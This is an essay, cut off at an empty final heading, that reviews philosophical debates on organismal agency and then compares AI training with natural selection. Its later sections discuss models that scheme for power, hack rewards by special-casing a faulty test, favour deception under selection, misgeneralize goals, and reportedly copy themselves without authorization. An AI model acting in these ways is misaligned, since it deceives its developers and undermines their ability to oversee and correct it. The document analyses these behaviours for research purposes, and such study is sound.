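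Organisms usually meet this condition because, as Grafen pointed out, most of their genes have the same maximand. Members of a group can often gain at one another's expense, and Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they resemble a single organism, as some insect colonies do. A gene cannot be in conflict with itself, but it lacks goal-directed and flexible behaviour and has only adaptations. Okasha thinks these three things can justify agential thinking, as Robert Wilson explains in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*.

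Treating genes as agents becomes useful when an organism's unity breaks down. Some flowering plants produce no working pollen because of genes in their mitochondria. Seeds carry mitochondria to the next generation but pollen usually does not, so these genes can spread if a plant without working pollen makes a few more seeds than other plants. Okasha says that this male sterility is a goal of the mitochondrial genes, not of the plant.

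Wilson objects that the condition is either too strict or too weak. If every trait has to serve the organism's fitness, hardly any organism qualifies, because selfish genetic elements are so common. If some disunity is acceptable, a biologist can say that the plant tolerates its sterility and doesn't have to switch to treating the genes as agents. The weaker reading seems right, because unity is a matter of degree in people too. But "tolerates" describes these plants poorly. In many species, the cell nucleus has evolved genes that restore the pollen, and a biologist who expected a conflict between the two sets of genes would know to look for them.

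Wilson's other example is harder for Okasha. Red fire ant workers with one variant of a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens that lack it, probably recognizing them by smell. One can describe this as the variant's strategy for eliminating its rival, but the workers detect and kill the queens, so it is just as natural to treat the workers as the agents.

### Four concepts of agency

Whether organisms really are agents depends on what an agent is, and Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agency. A minimal agent does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. A rat does something when it moves its paw to a lever, but not when a scientist moves the paw for it. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought the difference was whether the immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat.

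In a sense that comes from artificial intelligence research, an intelligent agent detects conditions around it and changes its behaviour in response, so even a thermostat qualifies. Economists call an agent rational if its choices are consistent enough to look like attempts to maximize some quantity. For example, an agent that chooses nuts over seeds and seeds over berries should also choose nuts over berries. An intentional agent acts because of what it believes, wants and intends.

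| | Bacterium climbing a sugar gradient | Plant growing towards light | Scrub jay storing food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligent agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rational agent | Unclear whether it chooses | Unclear whether it chooses | Yes, if its choices are consistent |
| Intentional agent | No | No | Perhaps |

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If its receptors detect more sugar than a few seconds ago, it tumbles less often, so it drifts towards the sugar without steering. In a plant shoot, a growth hormone accumulates on the shaded side, where the cells lengthen more and bend the shoot towards the light. Both organisms move themselves and respond to their surroundings, but these explanations involve no beliefs or desires.

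It is harder to say whether plants choose. A shoot facing a single lamp has no alternatives, but roots sometimes do. In 2016 Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh divided the roots of pea plants between two pots that supplied the same average amount of nutrients, one steadily and one variably. When the average was ample, the plants grew more roots in the steady pot. When it was very low, they grew more in the variable pot, which at least sometimes supplied enough. A rational agent might do the same, and economists' concept of a rational agent does not require a brain.

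The jay is the best candidate for an intentional agent. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues confined western scrub jays to one of two compartments on alternate mornings, and gave them breakfast in only one of the two. One evening they unexpectedly gave the birds nuts to store, and the birds put more in the compartment without breakfast. The jays might simply have associated that compartment with hunger. In a further experiment, each compartment offered a different breakfast, and the jays tended to store in each one the food it usually lacked. This suggests that they expected to want that food there, though a habit of spreading each kind of food around might have the same effect.

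Okasha thinks that people who say all organisms are agents mean something close to an intelligent agent. But white blood cells and thermostats are also intelligent agents, so this concept does not show what is special about organisms. He suggests that autonomy is missing, and none of the four concepts of agency captures it. Biologists who only treat organisms as agents do not have this problem. Dennett's intentional stance uses the intentional concept and Grafen's as-if maximizer uses the rational one, and both can be useful even if the organism has no beliefs and makes no choices.

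### Agency as an explanation

The philosopher Denis Walsh goes further in a passage quoted in *Autopoiesis, Thermodynamics, and the Natural Drift of Living Beings*, saying that only an "agent theory" can adequately describe what organisms contribute to evolution. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports that in 2022 Walsh and the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek defined biological agency as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. Agency in this sense does not require consciousness or intentions. They argue that the concept fills gaps in gene-centred accounts of how traits develop, how organisms inherit them and how new ones arise.

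One such gap concerns plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different phenotypes. Many plants grow broader, thinner leaves in shade, which catch more of the scarce light. Plants with the same genes grow narrower, thicker leaves in sun, so Sultan, Moczek and Walsh explain the difference by how the plant regulates its own growth.

They explain novelty in a similar way. *How cancer arises* describes *Pheidole* ants, in which extra hormone in well-fed larvae can switch on a normally silent ancestral pathway of development, so that the larvae grow into "supersoldiers" with enlarged heads. Once the new form has appeared, selection can favour genetic changes that make it more reliable. Walsh extends this reasoning to adaptation. If organisms tend to respond to new conditions in ways that help them, their responses give selection useful variants to work with and so help make evolution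 adaptive.

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda describes how a goal could explain behaviour. A cheetah turns left to catch a gazelle that has jumped left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had jumped right. An amoeba hunting a smaller cell also follows its prey, but by a completely different mechanism. Fulda argues that the goal explains what the two hunts have in common, and that researchers can test such an explanation by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the organism does what the goal now requires.

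### A concept without a research programme?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that calling organisms agents adds nothing to biology. If an organism's goals are just the outcomes that past selection favoured, then "agency" is another word for adaptation. If the goals are something else, biologists need evidence for them that is independent of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. A stem cell cannot report its goals as a person can, so if it dies without developing into a specialized cell, biologists have no way to know that dying was not its goal.

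They also reject a definition close to Nagel's, that a goal is whatever state a system reliably reaches despite disturbances. Animals reliably die, in many ways, but death is not their goal. Calling the responses "adaptive" does not help unless someone says what that means. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon afterwards, whereas males kept away from females live longer. To find out whether the frenzy is adaptive, a biologist has to count offspring, which brings the explanation back to natural selection.

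DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar point about mechanisms. Biologists can't predict when a wound will fail to heal by saying that the organism has the goal of healing, but they can by studying the signals between cells. Walsh and his colleagues say that the whole organism regulates its parts. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that no experiment can change the whole while leaving every part alone. Research on supersoldier ants supports them. In 2012 Rajendhran Rajakumar and colleagues gave a substance that mimics the hormone to larvae of *Pheidole* species without supersoldiers, and some of the larvae developed supersoldier features. The researchers explained this by the hormone and the ants' ancestry, without attributing a goal to the larvae.

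The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, calls this critique a category error. He sees agency as a phenomenon for biologists to explain, like photosynthesis, and not as a rival to explanations by selection or mechanism. Selection gave hares the ability to escape from foxes, but this does not explain which way a hare will turn or how a fox weighs its hunger against the danger of a chase. Ball thinks a theory of agency should describe how organisms combine such information and settle conflicts between goals. He compares agency with vision, which selection produced but which nobody could explain without optics and neuroscience.

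Ball is right that knowing why a capacity evolved does not explain how it works. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this, since they leave that explanation to the study of mechanisms. The remaining dispute is whether the mechanisms in a bacterium, a fern and a fox have enough in common for one theory to cover them. Researchers know the chemistry of photosynthesis and can measure its products, but so far they have nothing comparable for agency.

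Ball's defence also gives little support to Walsh's stronger claim. A phenomenon that needs explaining can still explain other things, as photosynthesis explains the oxygen in the air. But for agency to explain plasticity or novelty, biologists would need to be able to tell when it is present and what would happen without it.

### The dispute in 2026

The debate was still unresolved in late 2026. Ball conceded in Quanta Magazine in July that there was no proper theory of agency yet, though he was cautiously optimistic about one. Okasha told him that agency often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity. Sultan replied to the critics that her proposal was testable and that nothing about it was "spooky". In *Agency in evolutionary biology* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Erik Svensson called the concept redundant and reported growing resistance to it among biologists and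 philosophers.

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) took a middle position. They proposed testing whether something could have goals by imagining it moved to a random place in its normal environment and asking whether it could still maintain itself and reproduce. A human gene fails because it needs a particular position among the machinery that copies it. Most organs fail too, while most organisms, many cells and many insect colonies pass. The test identifies only candidates, so passing it does not show that a bacterium has a goal. Bourrat and Barron think that explanations in terms of goals can be brief and suggest hypotheses but may leave out important details.

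Researchers have also begun to look for ways to measure purpose. CASP's *Missions & Goals*, the website of a research consortium on biological purpose, lists projects on measuring purpose in platelets and on the mistakes birds make when building nests. A measure that worked for both, and predicted behaviour that separate models of platelets and birds missed, would be good evidence for Ball's view.

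### Evidence for real goals

Existing findings are enough to show that bacteria are minimal or intelligent agents. It is harder to show whether they have goals that explain more than their mechanisms and evolutionary history do. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. A biologist who assumes the bacterium is seeking food will usually predict its movements correctly, but one who knows which chemicals its receptors detect will predict them better. This favours treating the goal of finding food as a heuristic for predicting what the bacterium does.

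When researchers squirt irritating particles at the single-celled pond organism *Stentor*, it may bend away, reverse the beating of its hairs, contract, and finally let go and swim off. Fulda cites this as an example of flexible pursuit of a goal, but a fixed set of responses could produce the same sequence. The evidence would be stronger if researchers blocked all the usual responses and *Stentor* found a new way to escape.

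A goal that selection never favoured would be even stronger evidence of agency, because it could not itself be an adaptation. The biologist Michael Levin's group briefly treated pieces of flatworm with a chemical that disrupts electrical communication between cells, and some grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, the pieces regrew two heads, although their DNA had not changed. Something other than the DNA sequence had apparently stored the new body plan.

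Levin (2026) argues in *Ingressing Minds* that the properties of engineered organisms with no history of selection point to non-physical patterns, some of which are kinds of minds. This does not follow, because these organisms are made of cells that have a long history of selection, and an altered electrical circuit could account for the two-headed flatworms. Researchers could learn more by blocking the way pieces of these worms normally regrow. If the pieces still reached the two-headed form by routes that no flatworm had used before, we could predict more from a stored plan than from the known growth responses, and there would be a good case for calling that plan a goal. If the pieces only grew into malformed worms, the altered circuit would be enough to explain the results.

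## How far training a model resembles natural selection

A computer trains the AI models behind chatbots by adjusting billions of numbers until the models' output scores well. Like natural selection, training can build complicated abilities through a long series of small changes. Some AI researchers therefore draw conclusions about what training might do to models from what selection did to humans. The strength of that argument depends on which features the two processes share.

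### How training changes a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, many of which multiply something by a stored number. These stored numbers are the network's weights. They usually start out random, and training changes them. A loss function measures how wrong the output is. In gradient descent, a computer works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, which gives the gradient. It then moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

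new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a network has one weight, which it multiplies by the input, and the right output for an input of 2 is 6. Let the loss be the square of the error. With a weight of 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.8, to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step raises the weight to 2.28. The steps get smaller as the weight approaches 3, because the gradient shrinks with the error.

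Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the first phase of training a language model as learning to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles and code. The right answer is the text that actually comes next in the document.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score. In its simplest form, the model produces a response, a person or program gives it a reward, and the update makes that response more likely in proportion to the reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to give answers A and B, and happens to give A. If a reward of 1 would raise the probability of A to 62%, a reward of 2 would raise it to 73%, and a reward of 0 would leave it unchanged.

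### Comparing training with selection

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent on known answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Organisms in a population | One network's weights, over time | The responses that one network tries |
| What lasts | Gene variants, through copying | Changes to the weights | Changes to the weights |
| What plays the part of fitness | Reproductive success itself | A loss that developers choose | A reward that developers choose |
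| Where changes come from | Mutation and recombination, which are blind to what would help | A calculation from the error | Partly random trials, then a calculation from the reward |
| What the process alters | The make-up of a population | A single network | A single network |

The difference between blind and calculated changes matters less than it seems. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) analyses a single network whose weights undergo tiny random changes, each kept with a probability that depends on its effect on the loss. The network's average path over many runs is the same as its path under gradient descent.

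Blind changes are much less efficient than steps down the gradient, though. In a network with a billion weights, a random step that lowers the loss does so, on average, by only about 1/40,000 as much as an equally long step down the gradient.

Reinforcement learning can come even closer to selection. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) describes selection as changing the frequencies of types along a "natural gradient", which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the mix of types. If reinforcement learning uses the same kind of gradient to train a network to choose between two responses, the logarithm of the odds of the better-rewarded response rises by a constant amount at each step, as it did for the type with a 1% advantage. The probability of a response in one network then follows the same equation as the share of a type in a population.

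*Direct From Darwin* (2026) discusses a more general formula of Frank's, in which a change is the sum of a bias, noise, and a force multiplied by a metric. The formula covers natural selection and gradient descent, but also Newton's method, a standard technique for solving equations. It is too general to show whether a process will produce something with goals.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that selection does not require a population. His example is a single combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. If each wheel stops once it shows the correct letter, someone who tries one combination per second should find Dawkins's phrase about the weasel in about ten minutes. Arthur thinks gradient descent is a similar process, because poor settings of the weights change quickly and good ones last. He grants that the gradient biases the changes, but compares this to selective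 breeding. The comparison is loose, since a breeder chooses among puppies that already differ, whereas gradient descent calculates and makes one change without producing alternatives. Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding in this respect, because it tries different responses.

Gradient descent also gives less opportunity for hitchhiking. It estimates the effect of each weight with the others held fixed, a comparison that was missing when all the warm-coated bears also had heavy coats. A weight that has no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero and doesn't change. But when reinforcement learning rewards a whole response, everything in it becomes more likely, including a compliment that happens to begin a correct answer, until enough other responses have averaged the effect out. Both methods also have an equivalent of pleiotropy, because one weight affects many outputs.

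### Why this model has this trait

Sober argued that selection explains why a population contains warm-coated bears but not why a particular bear has a warm coat. This restriction does not carry over directly to training, because training changes the individual. If a network used to name Sydney as the capital of Australia and now names Canberra, training explains why that particular network names Canberra.

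In Sober's school example, Sam was admitted to a class because he could read, which his grandmother had taught him to do. Training a model is like the grandmother's teaching, not the admission rule. Training also avoids the problem of identity that troubled Sober's critics, because developers could have trained a network with the same starting weights on different documents.

The restriction applies again when developers train several models and release only the most polite one. Their choice explains why the public has a polite model, but the model is polite because of its own training.

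### What the human example supports

Selection favoured traits that raised our ancestors' inclusive fitness, yet people do not generally pursue fitness, as their use of contraception and lack of interest in sperm donation suggest. The best-known argument from evolution to AI is that a model, likewise, might not pursue the objective its developers train it on.

Humans are good evidence for the weak conclusion, that a model *need not* seek what its training rewarded. People can understand what fitness is, and know that selection shaped them, without wanting to maximize it, which is enough to refute the idea that an optimizing process always passes on its objective. The strong conclusion, that a model *probably will not* seek its training objective, requires humans to be a typical case and training to resemble selection in whatever respect caused human goals to differ from fitness.

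Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, uses thought experiments to show that people are not fitness-maximizers. In one, an operation would replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that served their fitness better. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but most people would refuse. Parents would also presumably still love a child who somehow exchanged its body for a computer and no longer had genes.

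Soares separates this from a more controversial claim, that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. His reason is that two goals that coincide in ordinary conditions can lead to different outcomes when someone pursues one of them to an extreme. This worry about what such an AI would do is reasonable, but it doesn't bear on how likely training is to produce one.

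The writer and researcher Kaj Sotala replies that fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its target. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and, from a population of 100, lets 36 pale moths, 36 intermediate ones and 8 dark ones reproduce. If each contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the allele for paleness leaves 45 copies for each original copy, and the allele for darkness leaves 32.5. The breeder's target was paleness, and these numbers only measure how strongly he selected for it. In nature, selection favoured pale moths on clean trees and dark moths on sooty ones, so it had no constant target.

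Sotala thinks selection gave people particular desires, such as to have sex, have children and look after them, and that people still have these desires. People were also weighing children against other things long before modern contraception, when some foraging societies limited family size by infanticide. He therefore takes the human case as weak evidence that a model would keep caring about what its training consistently rewarded.

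In Sober's terms, wild moths underwent selection for dark wings, as Sotala's description implies. One reply is that the moth breeder example reverses the order of causes. A breeder picks a colour, which then determines which moths reproduce, whereas nothing picked a colour in the wild. Soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, so more of them survived to breed. The two episodes of wild selection do have reproduction in common, but that does not make reproduction a target.

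The weak conclusion doesn't depend on who is right about this, and Sotala accepts it. The main disagreement is about how much the behaviour produced by the same motives is likely to change in a new environment. For example, people with ancient motives, such as compassion and fear of death, eradicated smallpox by means that none of their ancestors could have imagined. Sotala answers that those ancestors would still have understood why anyone wanted to eradicate it. Both points seem right, but we can't infer from either how far a model's behaviour would change if its motives stayed the same.

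### Evolution, a lifetime or a culture

Other researchers, including Quintin Pope, think training is more like how a person learns over a lifetime. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so genes cannot specify each connection separately. Selection affected people's desires indirectly, by changing genes that help build a learning brain. Training changes a network's weights directly, as experience changes the connections in a brain. On this view, human evolution is more like researchers' search for better network designs and training methods.

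Comparing training with learning over a person's lifetime also supports the weak conclusion. People come to value things that have rewarded them, such as music and friends, but few want only the reward signal in their brains, and many avoid drugs that they expect to be intensely pleasant. The comparison gives less support to the strong conclusion, because what people learn to want often stays fairly close to what rewarded them. It is also limited because a baby is born with evolved drives, such as hunger, whereas a network starts with random weights, so similar ways of learning could still lead to very different goals.

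*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that much human motivation comes from cultural evolution. If culture partly explains small families, they are poor evidence of what genetic selection alone produces. The same article predicts that the motives of AI models will also change after training, especially if the models have better memory and communicate more with one another.

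Humans are also only one species, and the conclusion depends on which species we count. *Pelagibacter*, an ocean bacterium with perhaps 10^28 living cells, is one of the most successful organisms by number of individuals, and plants make up most of life by mass. If we count every species, selection has hardly ever produced an organism that seeks fitness. But bacteria and trees cannot represent fitness, so they tell us little about what happens to a model that can describe its own training objective. If we count only species that understand fitness, humans are the only example. The conclusion changes again if we ask only whether behaviour still serves fitness, because bacteria generally do well by that measure and people in rich countries do not.

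### Selection inside a model and among models

Developers and customers also choose among finished models, and this process resembles natural selection in different ways than training does. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that selection will tend to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that meeting those conditions is not enough. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian, depending on factors such as how accurately it copies, whether small changes have small effects, and whether success depends on an individual's own features. They give most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process, by producing the variants or by choosing which ones survive.

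By these criteria, training a single model is hardly Darwinian, because the network does not reproduce and the changes to it are calculated. Selection among models is more Darwinian, because models differ, their successors inherit designs and data, and the less successful ones disappear. But engineers plan the differences, companies borrow ideas from competitors, and people decide which models to keep.

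Boudry and Friederich compare selection among models to domestication. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, which is the opposite of selfish. Domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Competition between companies need not make a technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because a disaster could ruin an airline. But Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has far more uses than an aeroplane, so regulators will find it harder to foresee how it might fail.

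Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) are less reassured in *Reply to Boudry*. They point out that developers have to judge a complex system by its behaviour, as a breeder judges an animal, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization by exploiting security flaws. This matters because the comparison with domestication assumes that people control copying. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent systems that reproduced and competed without supervision could be a grave danger.

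Müller and his co-authors also objected that when anyone can copy and modify a model, many different users do the selecting. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many people is still breeding, and that dogs and crops came from thousands of separate human decisions. He is right that this is not blind selection, but it can still have results that nobody intended if each user chooses what suits them and the harm falls on others.

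### A pattern in the network or the whole model

Researchers who describe AI development as selection disagree about what it selects. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* treats the unit of selection as a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside the network that influences its behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. Several patterns can exist in one network, much as many genes exist in one genome. A pattern that seeks reward for its own sake might produce the same behaviour in training as one that seeks reward as a means to something else. Reward alone would then favour neither, and researchers would need other tests to tell them apart.

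Biologists can locate a gene on a chromosome without first knowing what it does. But if researchers can identify a pattern only from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, they face the same difficulty Mayr did with his programs.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) treats the whole program as the unit of selection. In its model, AI programs design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. A program's long-run success depends on the quality of its descendants as well as its own performance. Suppose one program earns three units of computing power for its successors, but each successor earns only one unit for the next generation. Another program earns two units, and so does each of its descendants. The second line is ahead by the second generation. Harris also shows that if deceiving people brings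 a program more computing power than its usefulness warrants, the process favours deception as well as usefulness. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) combines the two levels. Its simulated tests select whole models, but the researcher tracks the "beliefs" inside them. Some harmful beliefs score as well on the tests as beneficial ones. When the group of such beliefs made up 10% of the initial pool, about 32% of the beliefs in the final models were deceptive. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the second counts any harmful belief that scores well, including some from other groups. The beliefs and their effects were invented, so the result shows what such tests could do but does not estimate how often real models deceive.

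The choice of unit affects what developers should expect when they try to remove deception. Training a model against deceptive answers changes the patterns inside it, but may weaken only the kinds of deception that the developers' tests detect. Discarding every model that fails a test leaves the remaining models unchanged, so any deception that the test missed survives along with whatever made those models successful.

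## What would show that a trained model has a goal

Suppose that developers use reinforcement learning to teach a language model to write programs. They run each program on ten tests, and the model gets more reward the more tests the program passes. One task is to average a list of numbers. The obvious method is to divide the sum by the length of the list, but one test uses an empty list, and the program then crashes because it tries to divide by zero. By the end of training, the model nearly always writes a line that checks for an empty list first. Someone who says that this model has the goal of passing the tests could mean any of three things:

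- Reward: training rewarded the model for passing the tests.
- Function: the check is there because it helped programs to pass the tests.
- Represented goal: the model represents passing the tests as an outcome, and writes the check because it expects the check to bring that outcome about.

The claim about reward is true because the developers chose the reward. The claim about function is plausible for the check, but it doesn't follow from the reward alone. For example, the model also closes every bracket it opens, and its programs would fail the tests if it didn't. But if it already did this perfectly after learning to predict human-written code, there were no unclosed brackets to penalize during reinforcement learning. In Sober's terms, there was then no selection for closing brackets during reinforcement learning, even though the reward depended on closing them.

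This also doesn't show that the model represents the tests. The check for an empty list could be a habit triggered by the word "list", much as touch may trigger a cuckoo chick's heaving. A developer could tell the model that no test will use an empty list this time and that every unnecessary line will lose marks. If the model believed this and was writing the check to score well, it should leave the check out. If the check was only a habit, the model should keep writing it, like the overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets they no longer liked.

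A model can also represent a goal that its training never rewarded. If a user asks a chatbot to seat feuding relatives at a wedding, it may plan for that outcome even though no one trained it to seat wedding guests.

### What a network's parts are for

On Garson's theory, learning can give functions to connections in a brain, and several philosophers have made similar claims about artificial networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training can give a network's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. A state has this function only if it is causally linked to what it represents and training favoured it because it carried that information.

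The link can be indirect. People who have seen dogs write about them, and models learn from that writing, just as most of us know about quarks only from other people. Developers then train the model further (fine-tuning), for example to give accurate answers. Suppose an internal state survives this training because it helps the model name Canberra as Australia's capital. On this account, the state's function is to carry information about the capital, and it misrepresents the capital if it leads the model to name Sydney. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that none of this requires the model to have a mind or understand language.

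Critics doubt that this training history connects a model's states to the world itself. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, concludes that learning to predict text produces states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then directs those states towards what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that a model's connection to the world comes from the people who rate its answers. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia earns a reward if its rater believes the same, whereas a frog that caught no flies would starve whatever anyone believed.

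The difficulty resembles the question of whether a frog's detector is for finding flies or dark moving things. When raters are right, the fact causes the belief and the belief causes the reward, so training can favour states that track either the fact or the belief. When raters are wrong, the reward follows the belief. The critics therefore have a strong case wherever raters often make mistakes, but a weaker one for the coding model, because a program that divides by zero crashes regardless of what anyone believes.

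*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes avoiding the dispute by ignoring training history. It says a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and a component has one if it helps the system do that. If a company uses a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is the chatbot's function, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component can have a function even if the engineers don't understand it. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted durable concrete, so on this definition the minerals' function was to form plates.

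Deployment functions and functions based on training history both leave room for malfunction and misrepresentation. The proposal's main argument for preferring deployment functions is that researchers who study a network's parts usually want to know how those parts affect its current job. This argument suits an engineer repairing a chatbot better than it suits someone who fears that the chatbot will deceive its users. If training reinforced an internal state because it helped the model fool its raters, the state would have no deployment function, since nobody uses the chatbot for that, but its training history would explain why it is there.

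### Goals without anything in mind

A heart has a function but no goal, and the same could be true of every part of a network. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning nevertheless gives goals to whole systems, whereas training on known answers gives them only functions. An image classifier learns to label pictures correctly, but its labels don't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action usually affects what the system faces afterwards. Butlin counts a system as an agent if it has learned to act in certain ways because of what those actions make possible later.

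One of his examples is a method called Q-learning. The system estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action. After acting, it moves the estimate towards

immediate reward + γ × estimated value of the best next action

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a coding system earns 0.4 on average if it submits a program straight away. Running the program first earns nothing, but it reveals any errors, and submitting the corrected program earns 1. If γ is 0.9, the estimate for running the program first approaches 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The system therefore learns to run the program before submitting it, and the later reward explains the earlier action.

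Butlin denies that models trained only to predict text are agents, because their predictions do not change the text they train on. A model trained by reinforcement learning to complete multi-step coding tasks would seem to qualify. But Butlin says his account does not describe what it is to have a goal in mind. He treats goals as standards by which a system's actions succeed or fail, so they are closer to functions than to represented goals.

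On Butlin's account, goals also depend on history. If developers trained a second network to copy everything the coding agent did, the copy would have no goals. That is consistent, but if both networks would respond identically in every situation, knowing which one has goals cannot help predict what either will do.

### Different motives that earn the same reward

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) introduce a way to predict what models will do. Their example is a coding agent whose reward combines the tests it passes with a score from a reward model, a network that rates its answers. They draw a graph of what the agent's actions cause, in which higher reward leads to more influence over the finished model's behaviour. To judge how strongly training favours a motive, they place it on the graph and ask whether an agent that pursued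 it would increase that motive's influence.

Training can strengthen even an odd motive. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where developers record its rewards. Editing the file would not strengthen this motive, because the training process uses the original reward, not the logged copy. But if the agent cannot edit the file, its best option is to earn a high reward by passing the tests, and training will then strengthen the motive.

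Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motives that could earn the highest possible reward. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself, and they group it with agents that want something close to reward, such as influence over the finished model. A schemer wants something else, and being selected is only a means to it. For example, an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible might pass the tests so that developers would release it and give it more power. A "kludge" is a mixture of narrow motives that happen to cover the training tasks, such as a motive to handle empty lists and another to write comments that the reward model scores highly.

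Suppose that one of the ten tests contains a mistake and expects the average of 2 and 4 to be 5. An agent that wants to give users what they asked for will return 3 and fail that test. The others could write a special case that returns 5:

| Motive | Tests passed | Behaviour when nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | Uncertain, but it may act as if a grader were present |
| Paperclips, with release as a means | 10 | Seeks power |
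| A mixture of narrow motives | 10 | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble training |
| What the user wants | 9 | Does what the user wants |

The reward slightly favours the first three agents over the one the developers wanted. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses an "honest test" that could separate some of these agents. Developers would truthfully offer a model control of its own training in an isolated environment. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, but a model that cared about being released should decline, because accepting might lead the developers not to release it. The test works only if the model believes the offer.

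### What a model brings to training

When several motives earn the same reward, other tendencies must determine which one a model ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris call these implicit priors, and one important source in current models is pretraining, the initial training on text. They think many models finish reinforcement learning without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned reward, because the models never tried them. Natural selection likewise can't favor a variant that never arises.

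They compare this to Bayesian reasoning, which multiplies the initial odds by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose that pretraining makes a motive to help users 20 times as likely as reward-seeking, and that the rewards then favour reward-seeking by a factor of 5. The odds are still 4 to 1 in favour of helping users. Longer training might raise the factor to 50, which would make reward-seeking the more likely motive.

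Other tendencies favor different motivations. Many long-term goals could make a model scheme, which gives scheming more ways to arise. But a schemer needs reasoning that connects its distant goal to the reward. Redwood Research suggests that part of this reasoning might fade if training never exercised it, leaving a model whose goal is simply reward. Narrow habits need even less reasoning but are less useful on unfamiliar tasks. Without estimates of how strong these tendencies are, the framework is more useful for listing possibilities than for ranking them.

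Mallen and Shlegeris also say that they use "motivation" only to model a system's inputs and outputs, without claiming that anything inside the network is structured like a motive or a belief. They point out that their definition can fit any behaviour, because we can always credit a model with a motive to do exactly what it did. Such a motive is like Grafen's as-if maximizer and does not show that the model represents a goal. A proposed motive becomes testable when someone specifies it before putting the model in a situation where different motives would lead to different actions.

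### Moving the coin

The best-known early test of this kind used a video game called CoinRun. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. It had kept its skills, but training had evidently not taught it to go for the coin.

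The experiment showed which of two features the agent's behaviour followed, but not that the agent represented the end of the level as a goal. A rule such as "move right and jump over obstacles" could have produced the same runs.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports similar experiments in other simple games. It calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and a substitute goal require different behaviour. The researchers also scored agents on the substitute goal, which they never used for training. Agents that did badly on the intended goal in distinguishing levels could still do well on the substitute, so they were not just confused by an unfamiliar level.

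*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to favour that position. They also looked for cases in which a model's written reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose the rewarded letter. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, so they are not enough to show that it has a goal. The preference for option A could also be as simple as the rule in CoinRun.

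### Changing what a model believes about its grader

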